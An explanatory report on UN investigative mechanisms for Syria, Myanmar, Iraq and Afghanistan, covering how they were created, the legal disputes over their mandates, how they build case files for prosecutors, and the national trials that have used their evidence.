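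The Assembly adopted resolution 71/248 by 105 votes to 15, with 52 abstentions. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted in favour. Russia and China voted against, as did Syria and Iran, but no state has a veto in the Assembly. Myanmar, which became the subject of a similar resolution less than two years later, abstained.

The mechanism won seven-eighths of the votes cast, but only a little over half of the UN's members voted for it. Some governments that abstained said they supported accountability but objected to the process. Singapore said this was probably the first time the Assembly had created a mechanism of this kind before settling its terms of reference. Ecuador warned of an "à la carte" system of justice that would erode the ICC's authority.

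Some supporters also had reservations. Brazil did not want the mechanism to share information with states that claimed universal jurisdiction but did not have the suspect on their territory. Argentina wanted it to avoid national courts without a sufficient link to the crime. Those courts were among the few that could use the evidence while Assad remained in power.

### Terms of reference and money

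The resolution, published as the UN General Assembly's *International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism* (2017), directs the IIIM to collect, consolidate, preserve and analyse evidence and to prepare files for criminal proceedings. The files can go to national, regional or international courts that have jurisdiction over the crimes or "may in the future" have it. The Assembly called on states to cooperate but did not order them to.

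The General Assembly gave the Secretary-General 20 working days to write the terms of reference. António Guterres, the new Secretary-General, published them in January 2017 as document A/71/755. According to the United Nations' *Note to Correspondents* (2017), a senior judge or prosecutor would lead the IIIM, which would build on other bodies' information and have a "quasi-prosecutorial function" that the commission lacked.

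E-International Relations' *The Syria Mechanism* explains that in practice this meant looking for evidence of who was responsible for a crime, what they intended and how they took part, for example by ordering it. Guterres planned to name the mechanism's head by the end of February but did not make the appointment until July, when he chose the French judge Catherine Marchi-Uhel.

According to the IIIM's *Mandate*, its terms of reference also let it share material only with jurisdictions that respect human rights standards, including the right to a fair trial, and would not apply the death penalty to the offences in question.

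Voluntary funding helped the resolution pass but left the IIIM open to criticism. Syria's ambassador, Bashar Ja'afari, said that donors such as Qatar and Saudi Arabia would decide the results in advance. Argentina, Guatemala and Mexico voted in favour but wanted the UN's regular budget to pay for the mechanism, to protect its independence. The sponsors agreed in principle and had included a promise in the resolution to revisit the funding question.

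The Assembly kept the promise three years later, when resolution 74/262 of 27 December 2019, included in IIIM's *Founding Documents*, brought the mechanism into the regular budget. Every member state, including Russia and Syria, then became liable for a share of the cost. In 2024 the Assembly urged Guterres to budget more resources for the IIIM's increased workload (IIIM, 2025). But IIIM's *Report of the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism* (2026) put the regular budget at the same level as in 2020.

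### Did the Assembly have the power?

Russia and Syria continued to contest the resolution after the vote. The Russian Mission to the UN's *Note verbale dated 8 February 2017* (2017, document A/71/793) and the Syrian Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 20 February 2017* (2017, document A/71/799) both argued that the Assembly had exceeded its powers under the Charter, that only the Security Council could create such a body without Syria's consent, and that courts could not use its evidence.

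Syria argued more fully from Article 12, which restricts the Assembly's recommendations on a situation while the Security Council "is exercising" its functions there. Two days before the Assembly's vote, the Council had adopted resolution 2328 on evacuations from Aleppo. Ja'afari argued that the Council was plainly still dealing with Syria. South Africa also cited Article 12 to explain its abstention.

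The Assembly's president, Peter Thomson, had answered this point just before the vote. Drawing on earlier advice from UN lawyers, he said that the Assembly had consistently read "is exercising" as "exercising at this moment". He added that it had often made recommendations on matters also before the Council, and that Article 12 was a particularly weak obstacle when the two organs were not considering the same item.

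Thomson also cited the ICJ's 2004 advisory opinion on the wall Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory. The judges had observed that the Assembly and the Council increasingly dealt with the same matter in parallel, and found this consistent with Article 12. The Council tended to concentrate on security, while the Assembly also considered humanitarian, social and economic aspects. Thomson told Ja'afari he could appeal against the ruling and have the Assembly vote on it at once. Ja'afari declined, but accused the UN's lawyers of deceiving the members.

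Thomson's answer was good but incomplete. Reading Article 12 to mean "at this moment" helps little when the Council had acted two days earlier. A more persuasive argument is that the Council was dealing with evacuations and the Assembly with evidence for future trials. The 2004 opinion concerned the Assembly's request for legal advice, not an investigative body, and the judges said that the request was not itself a recommendation. One could make a similar argument for the IIIM, since Article 12 restricts recommendations and creating a subsidiary body is arguably something else.

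Russia's main objection was that the Assembly could not create a body with more powers than it had itself. It called analysing evidence and preparing files "prosecutorial" work, which the Charter does not give to the Assembly.

Just Security's *Russia Maintains Objection to General Assembly’s Mechanism for Syria* replied that Article 10 lets the Assembly discuss and make recommendations on any matter within the Charter's scope. Article 22 lets it create the subsidiary bodies it considers necessary for its functions. The Assembly could therefore collect evidence to help it decide whether to recommend an ICC referral or a special tribunal for Syria.

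Article 11 also lets the Assembly discuss questions of peace and security, but requires it to refer any question that needs "action" to the Security Council. The ICJ said in a 1962 opinion on UN expenses that "action" here means enforcement, which the IIIM has no power to carry out.

This was central to Just Security's reply, which conceded that only the Council or Syria could create a tribunal with the power to charge people or force states to cooperate. The IIIM relies entirely on voluntary help and could not enter Syria without permission. On this view, "quasi-prosecutorial" describes the quality of evidence its staff seek and gives them no power over anyone.

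Russia's principle was also too broad. In 1954 the ICJ held that the Assembly, although not a court, could create a tribunal to judge disputes between the UN and its staff, and that the tribunal's rulings would bind the Assembly. But the Charter expressly lets the Assembly regulate UN staff and has no similar provision on criminal investigations.

Just Security's argument also has a weakness. The IIIM prepares its files for prosecutors, and the Assembly does not need them to decide what to recommend. Whether this work is necessary for the Assembly's functions depends on how broadly one defines those functions. The fact that the IIIM cannot compel anyone rebuts the charge that the Assembly gave away powers it never had, but it does not settle whether the IIIM's work is necessary.

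Russia and Syria also said that the Assembly had always obtained the consent of the state concerned before creating investigations of this kind. If so, the IIIM was new, but that would not prove that the Charter forbids it. The Human Rights Council, a subsidiary body of the Assembly, had also been investigating Syria without the government's consent since 2011.

Each side used past practice selectively. The opponents treated the practice of seeking consent as binding law but dismissed the Assembly's practice of acting in parallel with the Security Council, while the supporters did the reverse.

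No international court has ruled on the dispute, and delegates were still raising it in 2021, according to the United Nations' *Head of International Mechanism on Syria Presents Sixth Report*. National prosecutors have used the IIIM anyway, and by the end of January 2026 it had received 544 requests for assistance from 17 jurisdictions. The courts that receive its material apply their own rules of evidence, so Russia's view that the material is worthless does not bind them.

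### Myanmar: the same model in a smaller chamber

In 2018, the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar recommended that the General Assembly, or alternatively the Human Rights Council, create a similar body to work until the Security Council agreed to a referral or a tribunal. The High Commissioner for Human Rights had raised the idea in the Human Rights Council that summer.

Members of the European Union and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of mostly Muslim states, sponsored the proposal in the Human Rights Council. On 27 September 2018 the Council adopted resolution 39/2 by 35 votes to three, with seven abstentions, as recorded in UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Adopts 10 Resolutions and One Presidential Statement* (2018). China, Burundi and the Philippines voted against.

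Turning to the Human Rights Council did not remove the legal problem. The Council is a subsidiary body of the General Assembly, so if the Assembly cannot create a mechanism without a government's consent, the Council can hardly do so. But the sponsors needed far fewer votes there, and the Council already had the mission's findings.

The UN Human Rights Council's *Situation of human rights of Rohingya Muslims and other minorities in Myanmar* (2018) borrows much of its wording from resolution 71/248 and gives the IIMM the same work of preserving evidence and preparing files for present or future courts. The mandate covers the "most serious international crimes" and violations of international law committed since 2011. It therefore extends beyond the 2017 attacks on the Rohingya to crimes against other groups and to events after the resolution, including those that followed the 2021 military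 coup.

From the start, the IIMM also had a court that might use its evidence. Earlier that month, ICC judges had ruled that the Court could exercise jurisdiction over the deportation of Rohingya to Bangladesh. The Human Rights Council asked the IIMM to cooperate closely with any future ICC investigation. By contrast, when the General Assembly created the IIIM, no international criminal court had jurisdiction over Syria as a whole.

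The Human Rights Council asked the Secretary-General to allocate the necessary resources, so the IIMM did not have to begin on voluntary contributions as the IIIM had. The IIMM replaced the Myanmar fact-finding mission, and the Council let it use the mission's information. The Syria commission, by contrast, continued its public investigations and passed material to the IIIM under a cooperation agreement.

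The Human Rights Council extended the mission until its successor was ready, to give the mission's staff time to document, verify and preserve what they had collected. The IIMM began operating on 30 August 2019, eleven months after the vote. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Situation of human rights of Rohingya Muslims and other minorities in Myanmar* (2019), the mission had prepared its evidence so that the IIMM could use it.

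The handover gave the IIMM a large body of evidence on its first day. But the mission had collected that evidence for a public report and had applied the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", so the material was only a starting point for a criminal case. Myanmar's government had never cooperated with the mission, and in 2026 the UN Human Rights Council was still expressing regret that the IIMM could not enter the country either.

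### Iraq: a Security Council team that needed an invitation

Iraq took a different course because its government wanted help. Islamic State (ISIL or Da'esh) seized much of northern and western Iraq in 2014 and committed atrocities against the Yazidis, a religious minority, and other groups. In August 2017 Iraq's foreign minister asked the Security Council for international help in bringing Islamic State's members to justice. The following month the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2379, which created the UN Investigative Team to Promote Accountability for Crimes Committed by Da'esh/ISIL (UNITAD).

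United Nations University's *International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (2016)* (2024) identifies the IIIM as the model for UNITAD, the investigative team for Iraq. UNITAD's investigators also collected evidence to a criminal standard, but they could work in Iraq alongside Iraqi officials. They helped excavate mass graves, including at the Yazidi village of Kocho, which investigators working from Geneva could not have done.

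Iraq limited its consent to UNITAD. The team investigated Islamic State but had no mandate to investigate Iraqi forces or allied militias, which also faced accusations of serious crimes. The Council gave the team an initial two years and could extend that only if Iraq asked.

Iraqi officials complained that UNITAD was not sharing enough evidence with them. The UN was reluctant to provide evidence for Iraqi trials that could end in execution. Iraq also had no domestic law on genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, so its courts tried suspects mainly for terrorism. Iraq was UNITAD's main beneficiary, but it was able to end the team's work without a veto or a vote by agreeing in 2023 to only one more year, and UNITAD closed in September 2024.

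### Afghanistan: agreement without a vote

On 6 October 2025 the Human Rights Council adopted resolution 60/2, which created an independent mechanism for Afghanistan. The European Union led the initiative. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Rights Council Creates Afghanistan Accountability Body* (2025), the Council adopted the resolution by consensus. The resolutions on Syria and Myanmar had both gone to a vote.

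The Taliban have ruled Afghanistan since 2021 but did not hold its UN seat, so no official Afghan delegation was defending them. This may help explain the consensus. It does not make access to the country any easier, because the Taliban control it and had already barred the UN's human rights rapporteur from entering.

The mandate is broader than UNITAD's. Human Rights Watch expected the mechanism to focus on the Taliban's persecution of women and girls, but LRWC's *UN investigative mechanism for Afghanistan* points out that investigators can also examine officials of the former government and armed groups. The mechanism can therefore investigate crimes by several sides of the war, including some by people once backed by the governments that supported the resolution.

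The resolution created a mandate but could not by itself provide staff or an archive. In *Afghanistan UN Human Rights Council establishment of an independent investigative mechanism* (2025), the International Commission of Jurists welcomed the decision and urged states to provide enough resources despite the UN's financial constraints.

### What each choice gains and risks

| Mechanism | Created by | Host's position at the start | Duration |
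|---|---|---|---|
| IIIM, Syria | General Assembly, 105–15 with 52 abstentions | Opposed | Since 2016, no fixed end |
| UNITAD, Iraq | Security Council, unanimously | Asked for help | 2017–2024 |
| IIMM, Myanmar | Human Rights Council, 35–3 with 7 abstentions | Refused to cooperate with UN investigators | Since 2018, no fixed end |
| Afghanistan mechanism | Human Rights Council, without a vote | Taliban in power but without the UN seat | Since 2025, no fixed end |

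A Security Council resolution offers the firmest legal basis, especially when the host state agrees, and nobody could plausibly have claimed that UNITAD was created without authority. But a secure legal basis does not make an investigation impartial, and UNITAD's mandate left out one side's alleged crimes. The General Assembly and the Human Rights Council could cover every party because they did not need the host's approval. The Assembly can claim broader political support than the Human Rights Council, although the 52 abstentions on Syria show that this support may be limited.

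Access depends more on the host government than on the UN organ that creates the mechanism. The IIIM had no permission to enter Syria for eight years after the Assembly voted to create it. Its head first visited Damascus on 21 December 2024, two weeks after Assad fell. By early 2026 its staff were travelling to Syria almost every month and, with the new authorities' help, had begun collecting evidence for foreign prosecutors.

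Even so, Damascus had not answered the IIIM's May 2025 request for a permanent office, or its later request to station a single liaison officer there. The IIIM still needed approval for each mission. Syria also still had the death penalty, so the sharing rule that had caused friction in Iraq could limit what the IIIM gives to Syrian courts.

Regular UN funding reduces donors' influence and is steadier than a series of pledges. It also exposes a mechanism to budget negotiations among all member states, including those that opposed its creation, and to the UN's wider shortage of cash. The IIIM still relies partly on voluntary contributions to maintain its capacity, a dependence on donors that worried its supporters in 2016.

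UNITAD had access within months because Iraq consented, but Iraq could decide when the work ended. The IIIM had no access for years but outlasted the government that had refused to recognise it. If a government is likely to remain hostile for a long time, a mandate without an end date is probably worth more than early access, provided the evidence can be collected from abroad. However, staff may spend years preserving evidence for courts that never gain custody of the suspects.

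## Turning findings into case files for prosecutors

The UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar asked its witnesses and other sources for permission before handing its evidence to the IIMM. The IIMM's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that its staff then began reviewing the material again to determine whether it was good enough to hold individuals criminally responsible. Prosecutors need evidence that will withstand challenges from defence lawyers in court.

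### Why a prosecutor cannot rely on the report

Commissions usually leave out witnesses' names because the people accused may be able to find and punish the witnesses. But a defendant normally has the right to question the witnesses against him, and he cannot challenge the memory or motives of someone he cannot identify.

Interviewers for a commission also tend to summarise what a witness told them. A summary can support a paragraph in a report, but in court lawyers may argue about whether the words were the witness's own, and any difference from later testimony can make an honest witness look unreliable.

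The witness's consent may also be too narrow to cover use by prosecutors. A refugee might agree to have her account appear anonymously in a report but not want a prosecutor to have her name. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar recorded what each interviewee had agreed to and on what conditions, and planned to give other investigators access only on those terms.

The hardest problem is that commissions often make findings about patterns, while criminal courts try individuals. A hundred similar accounts may establish that soldiers burned villages across a district, but they don't show what a particular officer ordered or knew. IIMM's *Fact Sheet* (2022) points out that building a case against an individual also involves longer and more complex procedures than human rights reporting.

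### Collecting material and recording its custody

The IIMM's staff cannot investigate every attack in a civil war, so they first choose which incidents to investigate. They consider how serious each crime was, how strong the evidence is and whether a court is likely to take the case. They give priority to sexual crimes and crimes against children.

The IIMM's terms of reference, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 16 January 2019 from the Secretary-General* (2019), let it collect material such as witness accounts, bank records and satellite images from governments, UN bodies, companies, campaign groups and individuals. The IIMM accepts information in any language or format but asks people to contact it before sending anything sensitive, so its staff can arrange a secure channel.

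The terms require an uninterrupted chain of custody, which is a record of who has held an item and what they did with it. Suppose a deserter hands over a phone containing a video. Investigators would note when and where they received the phone, store it securely and work on a copy. Without this record, a defence lawyer can suggest that someone altered the video before the trial.

The mechanism's own record of an item starts only when the item arrives. The item's earlier history, or provenance, may be harder to establish, such as who filmed a video, who copied it and how it left the country. In 2026 the IIIM reported that its staff were spending time obtaining this information for evidence it already held, to make that evidence more usable in criminal proceedings.

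### Checking what the material shows

The analysts assess how reliable each item is and how much it helps prove a case, both alone and alongside other evidence, and they look for gaps in the evidence. With a video from social media, they may compare buildings and hills with satellite images to work out where it was filmed, and use shadows or other details to estimate when. They also check for fabricated images.

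The IIMM checks information from armed groups the same way it checks everything else. It has asked these groups to share their own investigations of alleged crimes, and some have cooperated. A group may want to blame its enemy or protect its own members, but its records can still contain names and dates that investigators can check.

Much of this work now depends on software. According to the IIMM's *Report of the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar* (2026), a computer vision system can search more than five million photographs and videos for particular weapons and military insignia. Analysts use another system to extract facts from the evidence and organise them around what a prosecutor must prove for each crime.

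The IIMM is also developing AI tools to translate Burmese. Most of its evidence is in Burmese or other languages of Myanmar, and a mistranslated military term could matter in a case about who commanded whom. Its staff therefore maintain a glossary of more than 8,000 entries in Burmese, English and Rohingya.

### Interviews and informed consent

An IIMM explainer for witnesses (2026) describes an interview intended for use in court. The investigator asks detailed questions, usually through an interpreter, and tells the witness not to guess. Witnesses should say when they are repeating what someone else told them. Afterwards the investigator reads the statement back, and the witness can correct it before signing.

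The investigator asks for the witness's consent to the IIMM sharing their identity and information with particular courts or authorities, and explains what might happen as a result. The witness can agree to some uses and refuse others, and the IIMM must record the answer. The witness can also stop the interview at any time.

This protects witnesses but can leave prosecutors without evidence they need. The IIMM may hold the best available account of a killing but be unable to share it because the witness has family in Myanmar.

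### Linking a crime to a suspect

Once investigators know what happened, they need linkage evidence, which connects the crime to a particular person. The people most responsible are often senior officials who planned or ordered crimes without going near the scene. Others may be responsible because they failed to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes.

To trace responsibility for air strikes up the chain of command, IIMM investigators collect evidence of where a bomb fell and what kind it was, then try to identify the unit that dropped it and the people who could have given the order. Nicholas Koumjian, the mechanism's head, reported in *Statement at the 63rd Regular Session of the Human Rights Council* (2026) that his staff had identified a number of units involved in attacks and the airbases they used. They had also identified commanders and interrogators at military detention facilities.

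Former soldiers can be especially valuable witnesses because they may know how commanders actually passed down orders. An organisation chart can show that a general outranked a pilot, but not whether the general approved a particular strike.

Proving what a suspect knew is often harder. At an August 2026 briefing transcribed by the United Nations, Koumjian discussed businesspeople who supply Myanmar's armed forces. A prosecutor could charge them with aiding a crime by showing that they knew they were contributing to it and carried on, but Koumjian called this "very difficult to prove". A charge of breaking sanctions might be easier to prove.

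### Evidence that may clear the suspect

Each IIMM case file must include exculpatory evidence, meaning evidence that may help the defence. Staff have to ask whether the suspect was somewhere else, lacked authority over the troops or tried to stop them, and they have to keep material that contradicts their own theory of the case.

A strict duty to include everything can conflict with promises of confidentiality. In 2008 ICC judges halted the case against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, for several months. The prosecutor had obtained documents in confidence from the UN and others, and could not disclose some that might have helped clear him. The same problem could arise if a witness told the IIMM something useful to a defendant but refused to let the IIMM share it. Asking witnesses early for consent to share their information reduces this risk but cannot remove it.

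The finished file brings together the evidence on the crimes, the suspect's role in them and the legal basis for holding that person responsible. The prosecutor who receives it still decides whether to bring charges, and may need to interview the witnesses again under national law.

### A hypothetical case: the commander of Prison A

In a hypothetical case, a commission interviews forty former detainees and finds reasonable grounds to believe that guards at Prison A tortured people in 2014 and 2015. The witnesses say that Colonel B ran the prison. Years later, a prosecutor in another country discovers that B is living in that country.

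| What the prosecutor must establish | What the commission has | What investigators must add |
|---|---|---|
| Guards tortured identifiable people | Anonymous accounts of beatings and electric shocks | Signed statements from people willing to testify; dates, rooms and methods; medical records |
| The torture was an international crime | A finding that torture was common in the country's prisons | Evidence of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, or of a link to an armed conflict |
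| B commanded the prison at the time | Detainees who heard guards mention him | Appointment and transfer orders; testimony from former staff |
| The torturers were under his control | A statement that the army ran the prison | Duty rosters; evidence that he could give them orders and punish them |
| He knew, or should have known | The inference that nobody could have missed it | Reports addressed to him; complaints; witnesses who saw him near the interrogation rooms |
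| He failed to act | No known prosecutions of guards | Disciplinary records and evidence of what he could have done |

The last four rows are about command responsibility. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty of his forces' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or punish them. National laws may set a different test. If investigators found an order from B to torture a detainee, the prosecutor could charge B with ordering the crime and would depend less on proving that B failed to supervise.

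Suppose the investigators find a transfer order showing that B left in March 2015, and a former guard who says that the interrogators belonged to an intelligence agency and ignored B. The transfer order would rule out command responsibility for torture after that date. The guard's account, if true, could defeat much of the remaining case and implicate the agency's officers. The commission's finding of torture would still stand, because it did not depend on B's authority over the interrogators.

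Some of this work can serve many cases. The IIIM, for example, has analysed evidence on whether the Assad government's crimes formed part of a widespread and systematic attack on civilians. A prosecutor with a case about one prison can use that kind of analysis without investigating the whole war.

### Deciding who may receive the evidence

A mechanism can offer evidence to a prosecutor or wait for a request. IIMM's *Guidelines for the Submission of Requests for Assistance* (2023) ask the prosecutor to identify the offences, the investigation and, if known, the suspects. The prosecutor must also state whether the death penalty could apply and how the authorities would protect witnesses. Each investigation needs a separate request.

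The staff check that the crime falls within the IIMM's mandate and consider whether the trial is likely to be fair. For example, they look at whether the court is independent and whether the defendant can choose a lawyer and question witnesses. They also consider the risk of torture in custody. The IIMM then replies in writing and may set conditions or ask for assurances. Recipients must promise not to pass the material to anyone else.

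Even when a witness agrees to disclosure, the IIMM may withhold information or remove identifying details if sharing them would be dangerous. It also has discretion to share evidence for purposes other than a criminal trial. This allowed it to give material, with some identities redacted, to both The Gambia and Myanmar for their case at the ICJ.

A UN rule bars both mechanisms from sharing evidence for death penalty cases. According to the International Peace Institute (2017), a think tank, the IIIM's rules also bar it from sharing evidence for universal jurisdiction trials held in the defendant's absence.

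The death penalty rule has already had serious consequences for Syria. By September 2026 a Damascus court had sentenced eight senior officials to death, seven of them in their absence, and human rights groups had criticised the fairness of the proceedings. The International Bar Association's *Justice for Syria* reported that the verdict had effectively stopped the IIIM from sharing evidence files with Syrian prosecutors.

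Critics can reasonably object that this withholds evidence from the courts closest to the victims. It may also deprive a defendant of evidence that could save his life, since the mechanisms hold exculpatory material too. But if the UN supplied evidence, it could contribute to an execution after an unfair trial, and nobody could correct the mistake. Witnesses might also be less willing to talk if their statements could lead to an execution.

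Syria could meet both concerns by agreeing to give a binding assurance that prosecutors will not seek the death penalty and judges will not impose it. The IIIM would still have to be satisfied that the trial was fair.

### What the mechanisms hold and what they can afford

| | IIIM, Syria (to January 2026) | IIMM, Myanmar (to July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 96 new batches processed in 2025 | More than 1,600 sources, 756 witness accounts and over 5 million photographs and videos |
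| Help given | Assisted 259 of the 362 investigations and prosecutions covered by requests | 146 packages of evidence and analysis shared |
| Cooperation arrangements | 108, with states, UN bodies and other organisations | 12, with states |
| Staff | 54 of 60 regular posts filled, plus 16 posts funded by donors | Regular posts cut by 20 per cent; half as many donor-funded staff as in 2025 |
| Budget pressure | Proposed 2026 budget 14.5 per cent below 2025 | 2025 budget cut to 73 per cent of the approved amount |

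These figures do not show which mechanism holds more. The IIIM counts a hard drive and the record of a single interview each as one batch. The IIMM's total of 756 witness accounts includes notes from screening conversations, in which staff find out what a potential witness knows, so not all of the accounts are signed statements.

The UN's cash shortage affects both mechanisms. Many member states pay their contributions late or not in full, so the UN cannot always spend the budget it has approved. UN Geneva (2025) reported the IIMM's reduction to 73 per cent. ISHR's *UN financial crisis* notes that member states approved only ten of the 14 new posts requested for the mechanism for Afghanistan.

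Donors have not made up the difference. The IIIM exhausted its trust fund in 2024 and lost 18 donor-funded posts that year. It estimated its shortfall for 2026 at $7.5 million, including $3.5 million for a possible continuing presence in Syria. At the IIMM, the only donor paying for projects on witness protection and the analysis of Burmese-language evidence withdrew its support.

The cuts affect prosecutors. The IIIM has declined some requests for analysis and witness interviews, narrowed searches of its archive and taken longer to reply. The IIMM has lost specialists in online evidence, sexual crimes and crimes against children. It has told all its investigators to prioritise the last two, but this does not fully replace staff trained to interview abused children.

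### Where the work breaks down

Lack of access remains the most obvious problem. Myanmar's authorities have not answered any of the IIMM's more than two dozen requests for information or entry. Some of these requests were for records of air strikes and of any disciplinary action that followed. Such records could help convict a commander who ignored crimes or clear one who punished them.

The IIMM tries to work around this by interviewing people abroad and using satellite images, online material and former soldiers. These methods still often require a government's help. Many witnesses live in other Asian countries, and the IIMM reports that important states in the region do not cooperate. France has been more helpful. An agreement that took effect in July 2026 lets the IIMM request access to witnesses there and lets French authorities request its evidence.

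The IIIM faced a similar obstacle with a case file on chemical and conventional attacks in Syria in 2017. To finish it, investigators needed government archives, witnesses inside the country and more material from the international chemical weapons inspectorate. The IIIM paused the file and moved its staff to work that could support a wider range of cases. This was probably a sensible use of a shrinking staff, but the file was still unfinished almost nine years after the attacks.

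Repeated interviews can harm survivors, who may already have told the same story to a campaign group, a journalist and a UN mission. Each retelling can be distressing and can produce small inconsistencies that a defence lawyer could exploit. The IIMM tries to avoid unnecessary interviews, but a commission's summary cannot always replace a signed statement.

When an interview is necessary, the staff assess the risks beforehand and may offer psychological support. In the year to June 2026 the IIMM carried out 137 risk assessments and directly supported 28 witness interviews. It cannot guarantee anyone's physical safety or grant a witness the right to live in another country, so it depends on governments for relocation.

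Several organisations may also collect the same evidence without knowing it. The IIIM holds weekly meetings with the Syria commission and the UN body searching for missing Syrians, and asks campaign groups to coordinate their plans with it. Under an agreement with OHCHR, the IIMM handles criminal investigations while OHCHR monitors and reports publicly. Even when organisations coordinate, evidence loses value if the one handing it over redacts too much. The IIIM has asked other UN bodies to redact only what is necessary.

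Finally, there may be no court willing to use a file. Victims and campaign groups have filed complaints in several countries about crimes in Myanmar. Prosecutors in Germany rejected one in 2023, and Australian police rejected another in June 2026. By July, authorities in Indonesia, the Philippines, Timor-Leste and Türkiye had not publicly responded to complaints filed there. The IIMM was sharing evidence with the ICC and with authorities in Argentina and the United Kingdom, and had begun confidential exchanges with several other countries.

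When the IIMM chooses which incidents to investigate, it considers how likely it is to find a court for the case. It also approaches national authorities to encourage investigations. This makes good use of limited money, but it could favour crimes with a connection to an interested country over equally serious ones without one. The IIMM can preserve evidence of the other crimes until a court is available. Its terms of reference require it to arrange long-term storage for its archives after its mandate ends.

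## Bringing the files before criminal courts

Without a Security Council referral, prosecutors can use a mechanism's evidence only if some other rule gives their court jurisdiction. German, French and Swedish courts have convicted people for crimes in Syria under national laws that cover crimes committed abroad. The ICC was able to open an investigation into crimes against the Rohingya because the victims had fled into a member state. Since Assad's fall, judges in Damascus have also begun to try his officials, but Syria's death penalty is an obstacle to UN help with evidence.

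### How a national court can try crimes in Syria

A country's criminal law normally covers crimes on its own territory, and often crimes abroad by or against its citizens. Universal jurisdiction requires neither connection, but its scope depends on each country's legislation. Germany's Code of Crimes against International Law, in force since 2002, covers genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes even when nothing links the crime to Germany. French law generally requires the suspect to live in France.

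Prosecutors can start work before they have a suspect. In 2011 German federal prosecutors opened a "structural investigation" into Syria, interviewing refugees and gathering evidence about the security agencies without accusing anyone in particular. When a suspect was later found in Germany, the prosecutors already knew a good deal about how his agency worked. A prosecutor can now also ask the IIIM to search its archive for the suspect, his unit or the prison where he served.

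Whether a case reaches trial depends more on where the suspect is than on how serious the crime was. German prosecutors may drop a case if the suspect is abroad and unlikely to come to Germany, and German courts do not try such cases in the defendant's absence. They therefore mostly try people who moved to Germany, often as refugees. Defendants have included guards, militia members and a doctor, but the most senior officials had little reason to seek asylum in Europe.

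French courts can try, convict and sentence a defendant in absentia, but he is entitled to a new trial if the police later arrest him. This lets prosecutors try senior officials who have not been arrested, but the court hears only one side unless the defendant sends a lawyer.

Immunity can prevent a prosecution even when the suspect's location is known. In 2002 the ICJ held that Belgium had broken international law by issuing an arrest warrant for the serving foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Foreign ministers, presidents and prime ministers have personal immunity, which ends when they leave office. Functional immunity lasts longer because it protects acts that an official carried out for the state. Many courts now refuse to apply it to international crimes. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, for example, ruled in 2021 that it did not protect a former Afghan army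 officer accused of war crimes.

### Koblenz, Frankfurt and Paris

The first trial anywhere over torture by Assad's government opened in April 2020 at the Higher Regional Court in Koblenz, Germany. The two defendants had worked for Branch 251 of Syria's General Intelligence, which ran the Al-Khatib prison in Damascus. In February 2021 the court sentenced Eyad al-Gharib to four and a half years for aiding crimes against humanity, because he had helped take at least 30 arrested protesters to the prison.

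Anwar Raslan, a colonel, had headed the branch's investigations section. On 13 January 2022 the court sentenced him to life imprisonment for crimes against humanity, including 27 murders and the torture of at least 4,000 people. Raslan had defected in 2012 and moved to Germany in 2014. He came to the attention of the German police partly because he told them that Syrian agents were following him in Berlin.

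Raslan's lawyers argued that he had lost his real authority in the branch and had tried to help detainees, but the judges held him responsible for what happened in his section. They also heard a forensic pathologist's analysis of the Caesar photographs, which Russia's ambassador had dismissed in 2014.

The IIIM's role in the Raslan case is unclear. Its 2026 report does not list the case, but the list covers only assistance that the IIIM has permission to disclose. IIIM staff later translated the judgment into English and Arabic and gave it to the new Syrian government.

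The IIIM lists the case of Alaa Mousa, a Syrian doctor who had worked in German hospitals since 2015. The Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt convicted him of crimes against humanity and war crimes on 16 June 2025 and sentenced him to life in prison. He had tortured detainees at military hospitals and a military intelligence prison in 2011 and 2012, and killed two of them.

The most senior Syrian officials convicted in Europe were tried in absentia in Paris. On 24 May 2024 the city's assize court gave life sentences to Ali Mamlouk, former head of Syria's National Security Bureau; Jamil Hassan, former director of Air Force Intelligence; and Abdel Salam Mahmoud, an Air Force Intelligence officer. It convicted them of complicity in crimes against humanity and war crimes over the detention and deaths of Mazzen Dabbagh and his son Patrick. The Dabbaghs had both French and Syrian nationality, so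 France did not need universal jurisdiction.

A defendant's high rank does not by itself make a conviction easier. In June 2024 a Stockholm court acquitted Mohammed Hamo, a former Syrian brigadier general living in Sweden, of aiding war crimes because the prosecution had not proved that his division took part in the attacks in question. The mechanisms' staff spend much of their time looking for linkage evidence of this kind.

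### What the IIIM contributed

By April 2026 the IIIM had received 560 requests for assistance (IIIM, 2026). They concerned 371 investigations, of which it had supported 270, as well as 31 trials. The last published count of requesting jurisdictions was 17, at the end of January. A year earlier the IIIM had reported 437 requests from 16 jurisdictions, so most of the growth came from authorities that already used it.

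"Supported" can mean anything from an archive search to expert testimony in court, and the count does not show whether the help changed a verdict. Some contributions the IIIM has disclosed are more informative.

| Court | Defendant | Outcome | Help disclosed by the IIIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Alaa Mousa, doctor | Life, June 2025; crimes against humanity and war crimes | Assistance, not described |
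| Paris | Sabri Essid, Islamic State member (absent) | Life, 20 March 2026; genocide and crimes against humanity | Evidence, a legal report and testimony |
| Solna, Sweden | Mahmoud Sweidan, member of a pro-Assad militia | Life, 4 May 2026; war crimes | Evidence and investigative work |
| Koblenz | Fahad A., former guard at Al-Khatib | Trial opened 27 April 2026; charged with crimes against humanity | Evidence and documentation of the prison |
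| Central Criminal Court, London | Salem al-Salem, former Air Force Intelligence colonel | Charged 9 March 2026; crimes against humanity and torture | Evidence |

In the Essid case, prosecutors had to prove that his crimes against Yazidi women and children formed part of a wider attack on civilians. The IIIM had already written a report on Islamic State's attack on the civilian population, and one of its staff explained the findings to the judges. The court also heard victims and other experts and saw Islamic State's own documents. It convicted Essid of genocide, the first such conviction of a French citizen by any court.

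Essid was absent, and the IIIM's rules bar it from assisting trials in absentia that rely on universal jurisdiction. His nationality probably explains why the IIIM could still take part, since France can prosecute its own citizens for crimes abroad without universal jurisdiction.

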